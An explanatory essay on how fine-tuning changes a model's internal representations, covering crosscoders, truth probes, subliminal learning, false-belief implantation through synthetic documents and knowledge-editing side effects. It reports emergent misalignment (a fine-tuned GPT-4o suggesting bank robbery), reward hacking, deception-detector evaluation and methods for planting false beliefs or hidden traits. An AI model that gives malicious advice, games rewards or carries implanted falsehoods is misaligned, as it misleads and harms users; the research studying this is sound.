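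The chat-only features look like things an assistant needs and a predictor of web text mostly does not, but they may not be new concepts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that has become active in different contexts. They found evidence of existing features being used differently in the first crosscoder's results. In 109 cases, a chat-only and a base-only feature had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and about 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different texts. The two models seemed to represent something in the same way but use it in different contexts.

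The count of shared features also calls for caution, because in the second crosscoder only 61% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two decoder vectors. For the rest, the two vectors were at least about 26° apart. If the crosscoder matched these features correctly, the variant still represents the same things, but a probe or steering vector from the original model would be slightly misaligned.

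### Small changes that a crosscoder misses

BatchTopK has its own bias toward features that both models use, because such a feature can reduce the reconstruction error in both models but counts only once toward the limit on active features. Minder and colleagues compare a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model with one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. Training favors the first because it reduces the total error by 1.2. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the effect on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. All the crosscoders they tried learned those 102 concepts later than the shared ones.

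They responded by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. This version recovered more of the one-sided concepts, but it also mislabelled more shared concepts as one-sided. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model from Alibaba, the new version found several features in Qwen for particular Chinese government narratives, while a standard crosscoder found only one broad feature of this kind.

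The figure of 134 may therefore be too low. However, when Minder and colleagues gave each model its own share of the active features, they found more chat-only features but no more that passed their test.

The bias matters more for narrow fine-tuning, which may alter behaviour through a few rare and small changes in activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that existing crosscoders consistently miss the features responsible. Their version is also trained to predict the difference between the two models' activations, which in the example above is (8, 15) − (6, 9) = (2, 6). It reserves a fifth of its dictionary for shared features and uses only the rest to predict the difference. To produce more differences to learn from, they had both models reply to general prompts and then ran each model on both sets of replies.

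The method was tested on ten fine-tuned variants, some of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Steering along the features it found changed the variants' behaviour in reproducible ways. The method outperformed those based on ordinary sparse autoencoders and matched the best methods that use no dictionary.

In a variant with an implanted falsehood about abortion, the strongest feature responded to text about abortion votes, with words such as "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". The original model could presumably already represent votes on abortion. A crosscoder can therefore classify a feature as specific to a variant even though the original model has every concept in the feature's label. Kassem and colleagues also steer the original model along the features they find, which tests whether it can already respond to a direction it does not normally use.

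### Similar activations, different features

For a simpler comparison, Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and ran the original and the variants on the same held-out texts (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). Chopra trained three of the variants on 2,000 examples and the fourth on 50. The training updated all of the variants' weights, whereas the gravity variant uses an adapter.

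Chopra first compared the raw activations. Their cosine similarity to the original model's stayed at 0.96 or above throughout training at all three layers tested, out of 26. Chopra then passed the activations through an existing sparse autoencoder for the original model and compared the resulting lists of features. The table gives both similarities at the end of training. The feature comparison in the table uses the largest autoencoder, which has about 262,000 features.

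| Training task | Raw activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The two comparisons are compatible. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% as long as either one. The autoencoder also sets a feature's activity to zero when it falls below that feature's threshold, so a small change in the activation can push features across their thresholds and substantially change the list of active features.

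At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation in how a variant's activations had changed. The training had therefore made a fairly simple change there, although Chopra found that it also disturbed features with no apparent connection to the task.

These results show that the original model's features were active to different degrees on the same text. They cannot show that the variants' own directions had moved, because the autoencoder's directions were fixed. Chopra takes these differences as a real change in what the variants represent, because the autoencoder did not change. But an autoencoder can also be inaccurate on activations unlike those it was trained on. Comparing the results with random changes of the same size would help separate the two explanations. If Chopra is right, these results, like those of Minder and colleagues, suggest that fine-tuning mostly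 affects when existing features are active.

### Reading a variant with tools made for the original

If variants keep the original model's representations, tools made for the original should work on them. In 2024 Kissane and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders trained on base models could usually reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. Accurate reconstruction shows that the features learned from the base model still cover the chat model's activations, but not that each feature responds to the same things as before.

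*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. The oracles were trained without any activations from fine-tuned models, yet they could recover information that fine-tuning had added, such as facts about a person, even when the model's input text did not mention it. For this to work, the variant must encode the new information in much the same way as the original model encodes other information. This evidence is less precise than a matched feature, because an oracle is a large network and can combine many weak clues.

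*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives stronger evidence because it also tested what a feature does. The study examined models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow kind of bad answer. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

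Wang and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary pre-training text. They applied it to the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activity had grown. They steered the models with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned variants' activations made them behave better. The rise in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

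*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and reduced misalignment in misaligned models to nearly its original rate. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. The original models had probably learned the features from such text, and the harmful training made the features more active.

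The same direction therefore has similar effects in the original and the variant, even though they behave very differently. It is less clear that the two differ in belief. A model that gives bad advice while playing a villain may still represent the advice as bad. In Wang and colleagues' tests, steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. They expected the representations to stay similar because the fine-tuning was brief. Longer training might require crosscoders instead.

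These successes are consistent with the probe failures that Duan reported. Fine-tuning can preserve a direction but shift the model's typical activation along it, or rotate the direction by 20° or 30°. Steering often still works after such changes, but a probe with a fixed offset may become inaccurate.

### Do related models share a private code?

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect they called subliminal learning, which seemed to depend on the models sharing an ancestor. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal,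 the student names cats more often than before, although its training data never mentioned them.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the student came from a different base model. They also gave a mathematical argument for why shared ancestry could matter. If the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student's starting model, training the student to match the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's alteration, even if the outputs concern something else. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation. A preference for cats changes a model's choice of numbers in ways that depend on accidents of its internal structure, and only a model with nearly the same structure can recover the preference from the numbers. Shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, so the signal does not seem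 to depend on what the numbers mean.

A teacher model seems to pass on traits through patterns in its output that affect only related models. Two later studies support this view. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher and 1.2% after. With an OLMo student and a Qwen teacher, the share rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested an ability instead of a preference. A teacher that was good at counting letters passed some of its skill through ordinary text to a student from the same model. A student from another model scored 9.5%, about the same as a control's 9.3%.

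Other results show that the code can also work between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. A Qwen student trained on the same sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied what teacher and student shared, one element at a time, in base models. It found that they need not share starting weights, training text, size or design for subliminal learning to occur.

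Common ancestry does not guarantee the effect either. Nief and colleagues did not find it in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen it depended heavily on the context. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of only a LoRA adapter, so they concluded that LoRA produces it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that the effect does not require LoRA. It used base models, while Nief and colleagues used chat models, which may explain the disagreement.

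These studies suggest that related models share many accidental associations that unrelated models mostly lack, such as which numbers become more likely when a model is thinking about cats. Unrelated models may still share the same concepts. Llama and Qwen can both discuss cats, and they may have the same concept of a cat by the usual criteria, even though one can hardly pick up a liking for cats from numbers the other generates. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also points out that experiments with a teacher that likes owls cannot show whether the student has acquired the preference or only a stronger tendency to think of owls.

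Unrelated models can share representations in a looser sense. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama sycophantic and used their crosscoder's shared features to translate it into Qwen's activations, where it made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. They had to translate it because the two models have different coordinates, whereas Wang and colleagues could use the same direction unchanged in GPT-4o and its misaligned variants.

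### Different dictionaries for the same model

Most of this evidence relies on learned dictionaries, and the same model can yield different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. A difference between dictionaries trained separately on two models is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

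Leask and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger autoencoders do not simply add detail to smaller ones, and that many features can be split again. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people and Germany. There may therefore be no right size of autoencoder for identifying a model's concepts.

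Counts of shared and specific features are therefore hard to interpret. For the same layer of the same two Gemma models, Minder and colleagues found 3,176 chat-only features with one training objective and 134 with another. They also examined a smaller crosscoder, trained by other researchers, that had 265. These counts are not enough to conclude that chat training gave Gemma 134 new concepts, or that the two models share 85% of their concepts.

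Many of the findings do not depend on having the right dictionary. A crosscoder uses one dictionary for both models, so differences between separate runs cannot by themselves make the models look different. Wang and colleagues used a single autoencoder throughout, and their steering results, which concern what a direction does in two models, would hold even if another autoencoder split the toxic persona feature into five. The transfer of activation oracles and many probes does not involve a dictionary. Together these results make it likely that modestly fine-tuned variants keep most of the original's directions but use some of them more, less or in new contexts. The evidence is weaker for long retraining.

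### From shared features to shared concepts

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The letters *g-i-f-t* are a vehicle that English and German share, but in German the word means poison. A feature is a vehicle, so finding the same feature in an original model and its variant doesn't show that it has the same content in both. The criteria for sharing a concept differ on what would show this.

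If the variant inherited a direction from the original model, and changing that direction still affects the variant's output, an originalist would conclude that the variant still uses the original's representation of gravity. This internal evidence is less important if shared reference is what matters, because the history of the word "gravity" largely determines what the word refers to.

Conceptual role theorists need to know what activates a feature in each model and what the feature does afterwards. Steering experiments provide part of the evidence about what it does. Some pairs of features pointed the same way but were active on different texts, so features that share a direction may still play different roles. If every inference counts towards a concept's role, the small differences that Chopra measured would be enough to make the concepts different.

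Suppose a crosscoder found a feature for gravity in both the original model and the gravity variant, with R close to 0.5 and a cosine similarity close to 1. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, we would expect this result if only a connection between representations had changed. But a crosscoder applied to a single layer compares representations, not the connections between them, so the result would also fit a conceptual role theory on which the variant has a different concept because it draws different conclusions about the planets.

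## What changes inside a model when a false belief is trained into it?

A crosscoder might show that the gravity variant still represents gravity much as the original model does, but not which claims about gravity the variant represents as true. Slocum and colleagues tested this more directly, using the cube law and 23 other false claims.

### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

The procedure starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. For the gravity variant, the description says that Newton discovered the law *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*³ and published it in his *Principia* in 1687, so the variant learned a story about Newton along with the new exponent. Each description also includes supporting reasons and consequences, which help settle questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length.

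A language model then turns the description into documents. It lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and proposes specific documents of each type. It then writes, criticises and revises them. The 40,000 documents for one claim total about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

The variant learns from these documents by predicting each next token, as models do with web pages. Every document begins with a fixed tag, which is part of the input but which the variant is not trained to predict. Training with the tag teaches the variant to bring up the claim mainly when the tag is present. The tag and the ordinary web pages in the mix together make the variant less likely to mention the claim in answers about other things.

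This training objective does not distinguish a change of belief from a change of concept. A model could get better at predicting the documents by changing its beliefs about gravity, by using the word "gravity" to mean something else, or by learning what documents of this kind usually contain.

Variety in the documents helps to rule out the last of these. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a description instead of varied documents. These models still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied the claim much less in tasks and inferences that involved it indirectly. The false belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 varied documents, and the least plausible claims benefited from more.

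A very small change to the weights can be enough to implant a false belief. Slocum and colleagues normally used LoRA adapters of rank 64. A rank-1 adapter worked much worse after one pass through the documents but implanted beliefs strongly after ten. This fits the idea that the training alters a connection and leaves most of the original model's representations unchanged, although a small change to the weights can also alter many representations slightly.

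### Prompts, direct edits and documents

Slocum and colleagues compared this procedure with two others, prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each false claim and kept the most convincing one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer where a model appears to store a fact and changes one table of weights there. After the change, the activations for the fact's subject lead to a new answer, for example 450°F instead of 350°F for baking a cake. AlphaEdit also restricts the change so that it disturbs other knowledge as little as possible. Each edit handles only a short sentence, so the researchers split each description into many single claims.

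The 24 claims fell into four groups by plausibility. Five were about events after the model's training data ended, and five were about earlier events that could easily have turned out differently. Another five were technical claims that sound reasonable to a non-expert. The remaining nine, including the cube law, conflicted with basic knowledge.

The first measure of a belief's depth was whether the model used the claim when nobody had asked about it. To test the claim about cakes, the researchers asked for code to run a smart oven, safety advice for bakery kitchens, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth. Prompted models and models trained on documents both applied the claims widely, though less so in practical tasks when the claim was blatantly false. AlphaEdit often changed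 one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief.

The training documents were all in English, but the variants gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Beckmann and Queloz would expect this result if the training had changed a connection to a concept that the languages share, but the result would be surprising if the variants had only learned to continue English sentences about the claim.

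The second measure was whether the belief survived a challenge. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Prompted models then gave far fewer false answers, but models trained on documents gave only slightly fewer. More time to reason did not help either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason before it answers, and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it wrote that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes but still settled on 450°F. This may reflect the model's training more than the depth of the belief, since that training may never have rewarded the model for questioning what it believes.

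Outside evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the trained models gave up many of their false beliefs. But a search result with the false account had a comparable effect on the original model, which had started with the true belief. Both results seem to reflect how readily models accept authoritative text in their context, which makes them poor evidence that the trained beliefs were shallow.

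The more plausible a false claim was, the easier it was to instill. Before training, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. Across the claims, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in most measures of success. When the model saw the true and false descriptions side by side and had to choose the more likely one, neither prompting nor document training produced much belief in the blatantly false claims.

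### What the truth probes found

The third measure was whether the model represented the implanted claim the way it represents things it knows. Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on short descriptions of real things, such as a Colombian airline, each followed by a right or wrong category, such as "company" or "artist". The probe used the layer 35 activation at the last token. Slocum and colleagues then applied the probe to questions about the implanted claims. For gravity, one question was about the equation for gravitational attraction, and the probe scored the activations once with the square law as the answer and once with the cube law.

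A question counted towards the implanted belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. Both prompting and document training did well on this test, except on the most blatant falsehoods. So the probe gave similar results for prompted beliefs, which the models usually abandoned under pressure, and trained beliefs, which they usually kept. But when the researchers added the system prompt about having learned something false, the probe's readings fell further in the prompted models than in the trained ones.

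In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that would expose the implanted falsehoods. They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents for 20 false claims and 20 true ones, then added 20 topics that the training had not touched. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true statements from false ones, labelling the implanted falsehoods as false, and tested it on the remaining topic. They repeated this for each topic. Because the model had also learned true claims from synthetic documents, the probe could not succeed merely by recognising material that came from them.

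The table shows how models trained on documents did on three of the tests.

| Kind of claim | Example | When criticising a text that states the claim | Standard truth probe | Falsehoods exposed by the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Usually missed the falsehood | Mostly "true" | None |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually missed the falsehood | Mostly "true" | 2 of 5 |
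| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually missed the falsehood | Mostly "true" | All |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often found the falsehood | Less often "true" | All |

The stricter probe found a direction that separated the technical and blatant falsehoods from the truth, but found none for the most plausible implanted claims. It separated the technical falsehoods even though the standard probe usually classified them as true.

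That direction does not necessarily represent disbelief. Slocum and colleagues compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that it partly tracked false statements and conspiracy theories, as one would expect of a truth probe, but also "what if" scenarios and whether something is normal or surprising. The synthetic documents contain far more words for surprise than ordinary web text, because their writer tended to present the false claims as unexpected discoveries. A model could represent a claim as surprising and still believe it.

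### Did the belief change, or the direction?

When a probe scores the cube law as true in the variant, the model's belief may have changed or, as with the swapped entries, the direction may have changed. Checking the probe on statements that the training did not cover can help distinguish the two.

A change in a model's truth scores can reflect a general shift in its activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject. Slocum and colleagues found such a bias on unrelated web text when they trained models on the documents alone. A constant shift in the activations adds the same amount to every score. Suppose it adds 2, and the original model's scores were 1 for the square law, −1 for the cube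 law and −2 for "Rome is the capital of France". The variant's scores are then 3, 1 and 0. The cube law now scores as true, but subtracting 2 from every score restores the original values, so the variant's belief has not changed. The test used by Slocum and colleagues guards against this error because it also requires the square law to score as false.

The original model is another useful control. When Slocum and colleagues applied their probes to statements written as chat exchanges, the false claims scored fairly high even in the original model, which had not been trained to believe them. They concluded that the probes might not work well in that format.

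Slocum and colleagues appear to have fitted the probe on the variant's own activations, which also corrects for a direction that has rotated. But a probe that correctly classifies every statement the training did not target may still misclassify the implanted claim.

To see why, suppose the variant's activations have only two entries. The first records whether the model takes a statement to be true, and the second records how likely people are to assert it. Probe A averages the two entries, so its weights are (0.5, 0.5). Probe B uses only the first, so its weights are (1, 0). Neither probe has an offset.

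| Statement | Activation | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | (−2, −2) | −2 | −2 |
| Gravity weakens with the square of distance | (1, −3) | −1 | 1 |
| Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | (−1, 3) | 1 | −1 |

Both probes are right about Paris and Rome, and would be right about any other statements for which the two entries agree. But Probe A indicates that the variant believes the cube law, while Probe B indicates that it still believes the square law and has only learned what the documents assert. Adding more capitals to the calibration set would not show which probe is right. A researcher would need statements whose truth and popularity differ, such as common misconceptions that the original model reliably rejects. Even then, truth might correlate with some third property across the whole calibration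 set.

Slocum and colleagues used their stricter probe to search for something like Probe B. They found it for the blatant and technical falsehoods, so the standard probe's readings are not enough to determine what those variants believe. They did not find it for the most plausible claims, which weakens the case that the model still represents those claims as false. This result does not rule out that possibility, because the search covered only linear directions at one layer of one small model.

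Even a well-calibrated probe would not establish what "gravity" means in the variant. If the word had come to mean the tidal force, the probe would be right to score the cube sentence as true, since tidal force does weaken with the cube of distance, and scores for statements about Paris would not reveal the change in meaning. A high score for "gravity makes apples fall" would count against this interpretation. But a meaning holist could reply that the scores show only which sentences the variant treats as true, and that its concept of gravity may still be slightly different.

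### Belief or sustained pretence?

The variants may be following the documents as a script, like an actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" every night without believing it. Deciding whether they are requires a standard for attributing beliefs. Slocum and colleagues chose to look at use, robustness and internal representation together, drawing partly on work by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein about standards for belief in language models.

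Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt Daniel Dennett's standard that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. On this view, an internal representation of a claim may be enough for believing it but is not necessary, so a truth probe provides only part of the evidence about what a model believes. Philosophers who hold that beliefs are internal representations would give the probe more weight.

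Dennett's standard is hard to apply to a chatbot. Beliefs and desires together explain actions, so an observer who knows what an animal wants can often infer what it believes from what it does. But nobody knows with much confidence what a language model wants, if anything. In a plain conversation, a model also does little except produce text, so an observer cannot compare what it says with what it does. Smith and colleagues, who credit Levinstein and Herrmann with discussing such problems earlier, had hoped to avoid these problems by training known beliefs into models, which would have given them clear examples of honest and dishonest statements. They concluded that this does not work, because checking whether the training succeeded requires the same tests as checking any other belief.

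Experiments by Smith and colleagues suggest that one way to recognise pretence is to tell a model it can stop role-playing and see whether it drops the claim. When a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was a secret agent, or gave it some other far-fetched role, Gemini nearly always dropped the role when told it could stop. When a prompt simply stated that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini was hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues concluded that the plain statement had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. They explain this by proposing that models are more likely to believe prompts they find plausible, which fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that plausibility matters.

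Slocum and colleagues compared trained belief with pretence more directly. They told an unedited model to pretend that a false claim was true. It answered direct questions much as the trained variants did, but it mostly dropped the claim when they also told it to examine its reasoning. In another test, where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model abandoned the claim far more often than the trained variants did for the technical falsehoods and the earlier events.

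Two further experiments changed the training. In one, every document opened with a warning that its contents were false. This weakened belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the other false claims, even though the models could easily identify the documents as false when asked. In the other, the researchers trained a model on chats with a system prompt instructing it to pretend that the claim was true. Without that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training had changed only how the model plays a role. If so, ordinary document training changes something else, since its effects persist without an instruction to pretend.

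For the plausible claims, these results favour belief over pretence. They support belief less strongly for the gravity variant, because its claim is among those that warnings weakened and that models often rejected when criticising a text. But simple pretence doesn't fit well either, because the variant uses the cube law in physics problems without being told to play a part. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some earlier experiments on document training, proposes that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of clear-cut beliefs. On this view, the gravity variant would have some of the tendencies that go with believing the cube law but not others.

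Which tendencies matter depends on what someone wants to predict. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted most of the tests by Slocum and colleagues to a belief about reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). The implanted belief was meant to keep models that later learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned more broadly, but it failed to prevent this. A belief can therefore influence a model's answers without influencing what the model learns from later training.

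## How far does a change in one belief spread to other concepts?

Meaning holists would expect the cube law to change the gravity variant's concept of gravity and, slightly, its concepts of planets, apples and everything connected with them. Some change in the representations is almost certain, because the adapter acts on every token. The important questions are how large the change is, how far it spreads, and whether it comes from the new belief or from the way researchers implanted it.

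A change in one belief can change others without changing any concept. Someone who learns that a friend has moved to Miami will conclude that the friend lives in Florida, and this doesn't require a new concept of Florida. A model that drew no such conclusions would hardly have the new belief. Evidence for holism would have to include changes beyond the conclusions that follow from the new belief.

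### Ripple effects

The early studies edited single facts directly in a model's weights, as AlphaEdit does. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami). An edit changes the object, and its ripple effect is the set of other facts that the model must add, change or delete to stay consistent with the edit. Changing Rome's country from Italy to France has a large ripple effect, because it also changes facts such as which country the Colosseum is in, while giving the singer Prince another sibling has a small one.

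Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark from thousands of such edits, with about 20 to 25 test questions for each. After the edit about Prince, some questions test whether the model infers what follows from it. The model should say that Prince is a sibling of the new sibling, and it should name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Other questions test whether it can still name his mother and his other siblings. The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

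Three editing methods had average scores of 38% to 66% across the models tested. The new fact nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject, but it often did not carry over to the fact's logical consequences. The edits also damaged other facts about the subject. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, still gave correct answers to only 34% to 39% of questions about properties that the edit should not have changed, such as the identity of Prince's mother.

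The models did better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, this approach scored 29 points higher than the editing method ROME. That model evidently had the concepts to work out many of the consequences, so the edits explain the poor results after editing better than a lack of concepts does.

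These results provide little evidence about distant concepts, because the questions cover only facts within two steps of the edited one. Cohen and colleagues point out that the benchmark does not test whether changing the capital of France alters a model's answer about the population of Poland.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that the side effects of an edit come mainly from correlations among a model's internal representations. Baser and colleagues, cited in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), try to predict ripple effects from how entangled the representations are. If this is right, an edit spreads to whatever the model represents in a correlated way, whether or not it follows from the edited fact. Holists usually have inferential connections in mind, so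 such side effects would not be clear evidence for their view.

### Representation shattering

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied how an edit changes a model's representations. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial world of 2,048 entities, which form three rings, each in a different random order. The facts in this world are about which entity lies one to four steps from another in one of the rings. The model learned them from sequences that move from entity to entity, and its activations for the entities also came to form rings.

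The researchers then used ROME to change single facts. Even a successful edit could distort the representations of many other entities, and in some cases it destroyed the ring altogether. This damage, which they call representation shattering, was worse when the edit moved an entity further around its ring, and it came with errors in recalling facts and in reasoning from them. They found similar damage after editing facts about the days of the week in Llama and in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

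This result supports holism less strongly than it seems to, because it was made more likely by the design of the artificial world. The entities in that world have no properties apart from their places in the rings, so each fact is a large part of what there is to know about an entity. The concept of gravity has many more connections, and most of them don't depend on the exponent.

The edits may also have had no consistent set of consequences. Suppose an edit makes Friday the day after Tuesday. The day before Friday should then be Tuesday, but the model has also learned that it is Thursday, and Wednesday no longer has a clear place. No order of the days fits the edit and keeps everything else the same. Nishi and colleagues raise a similar problem about real facts. If a model learns that Reggie Miller rather than Michael Jordan was the NBA's most valuable player in 1998, it is unclear whether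 it should also conclude that Jordan's team missed the finals. Synthetic documents partly avoid this problem because they describe a whole world in which the new claim is true.

### The same belief with less disturbance

Implanting the same belief by two methods is one way to separate the effects of the belief from those of the training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, using synthetic documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI model, PRISM-4. The documents described PRISM-4 as having one of four unusual habits, such as a concern for animal welfare, and the researchers trained a separate variant for each.

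Researchers usually train models on such documents after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Nutter and colleagues compared this direct method with one they call grafting, which trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.80 after post-training. If training the base model on the documents raises the weight to 0.55, the grafted model's weight is 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. Direct training starts from 0.80 instead, and may disrupt what the model learned in post-training.

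To measure side effects, the researchers used 50 real entities, 49 entities from well-known fiction, and 47 invented ones, such as Orrenhaus Labs. The documents were not about any of these. The researchers prompted the model about each one with text like "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They call a shrinking gap between real and unreal entities *reality drift*. The table shows averages over the four variants of Qwen3-14B, in points out of 100.

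| Measure | Before training | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Nexus Research and PRISM-4 are real | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Gap between real and made-up entities | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Gap between real and fictional entities | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |

After direct training, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% before training. These figures compare the probabilities of two words, which often made up little of the total probability, so Nutter and colleagues also sampled answers and had another model judge them. Among answers that took a clear position, the directly trained variants treated made-up entities as real 58% of the time and the grafted variants about 11%. For fictional entities, the figures were 30% and 8%.

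The gap between real and made-up entities shrank by 56 points after direct training but by only 18 after grafting. If believing in Nexus Research had itself changed the model's other concepts, both methods should have produced about the same drift. Most of the drift under direct training therefore seems to come from the method.

The belief may not explain the remaining 18 points either. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on a mixture of the documents and ordinary web text, then did the post-training themselves. This model believed in Nexus Research about as strongly as the others, but its scores for made-up entities were only 5 points above a control model's, which had never seen the documents. The post-training used about 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use.

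The timing of the training seems to matter most. Nutter and colleagues used OLMo 3, which has published versions from each stage of its training. They trained adapters at several stages and added them to the final instruction-following version. The adapter from before post-training reduced the gap between real and made-up entities from 72.1 to 69.5 points, while the later ones reduced it to between 41.8 and 48.7. They suggest that training on synthetic documents interferes with whatever post-training does to make a model coherent.

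One objection is that grafting may change a model less than direct training does. In Llama 3.3 70B, the grafted variants believed in Nexus Research as strongly as the directly trained ones but showed PRISM-4's habits much less. To address this objection, the researchers ran an experiment with five false facts, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Direct training implanted these facts more strongly than grafting, so the researchers also tested the directly trained models at an earlier stage of training, when their beliefs were about as strong as those of the grafted models.

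| Qwen3-14B, averages for five false facts | Strength of belief | Gap between real and made-up entities |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 87.3 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| Direct training, earlier stage | 84.2 | 60.3 |
| Direct training, complete | 92.8 | 67.4 |

When the beliefs were similarly strong, direct training reduced the gap by 27 points and grafting reduced it by about 7. Finishing the direct training strengthened the beliefs but restored some of the gap, so stronger beliefs did not bring more disturbance.

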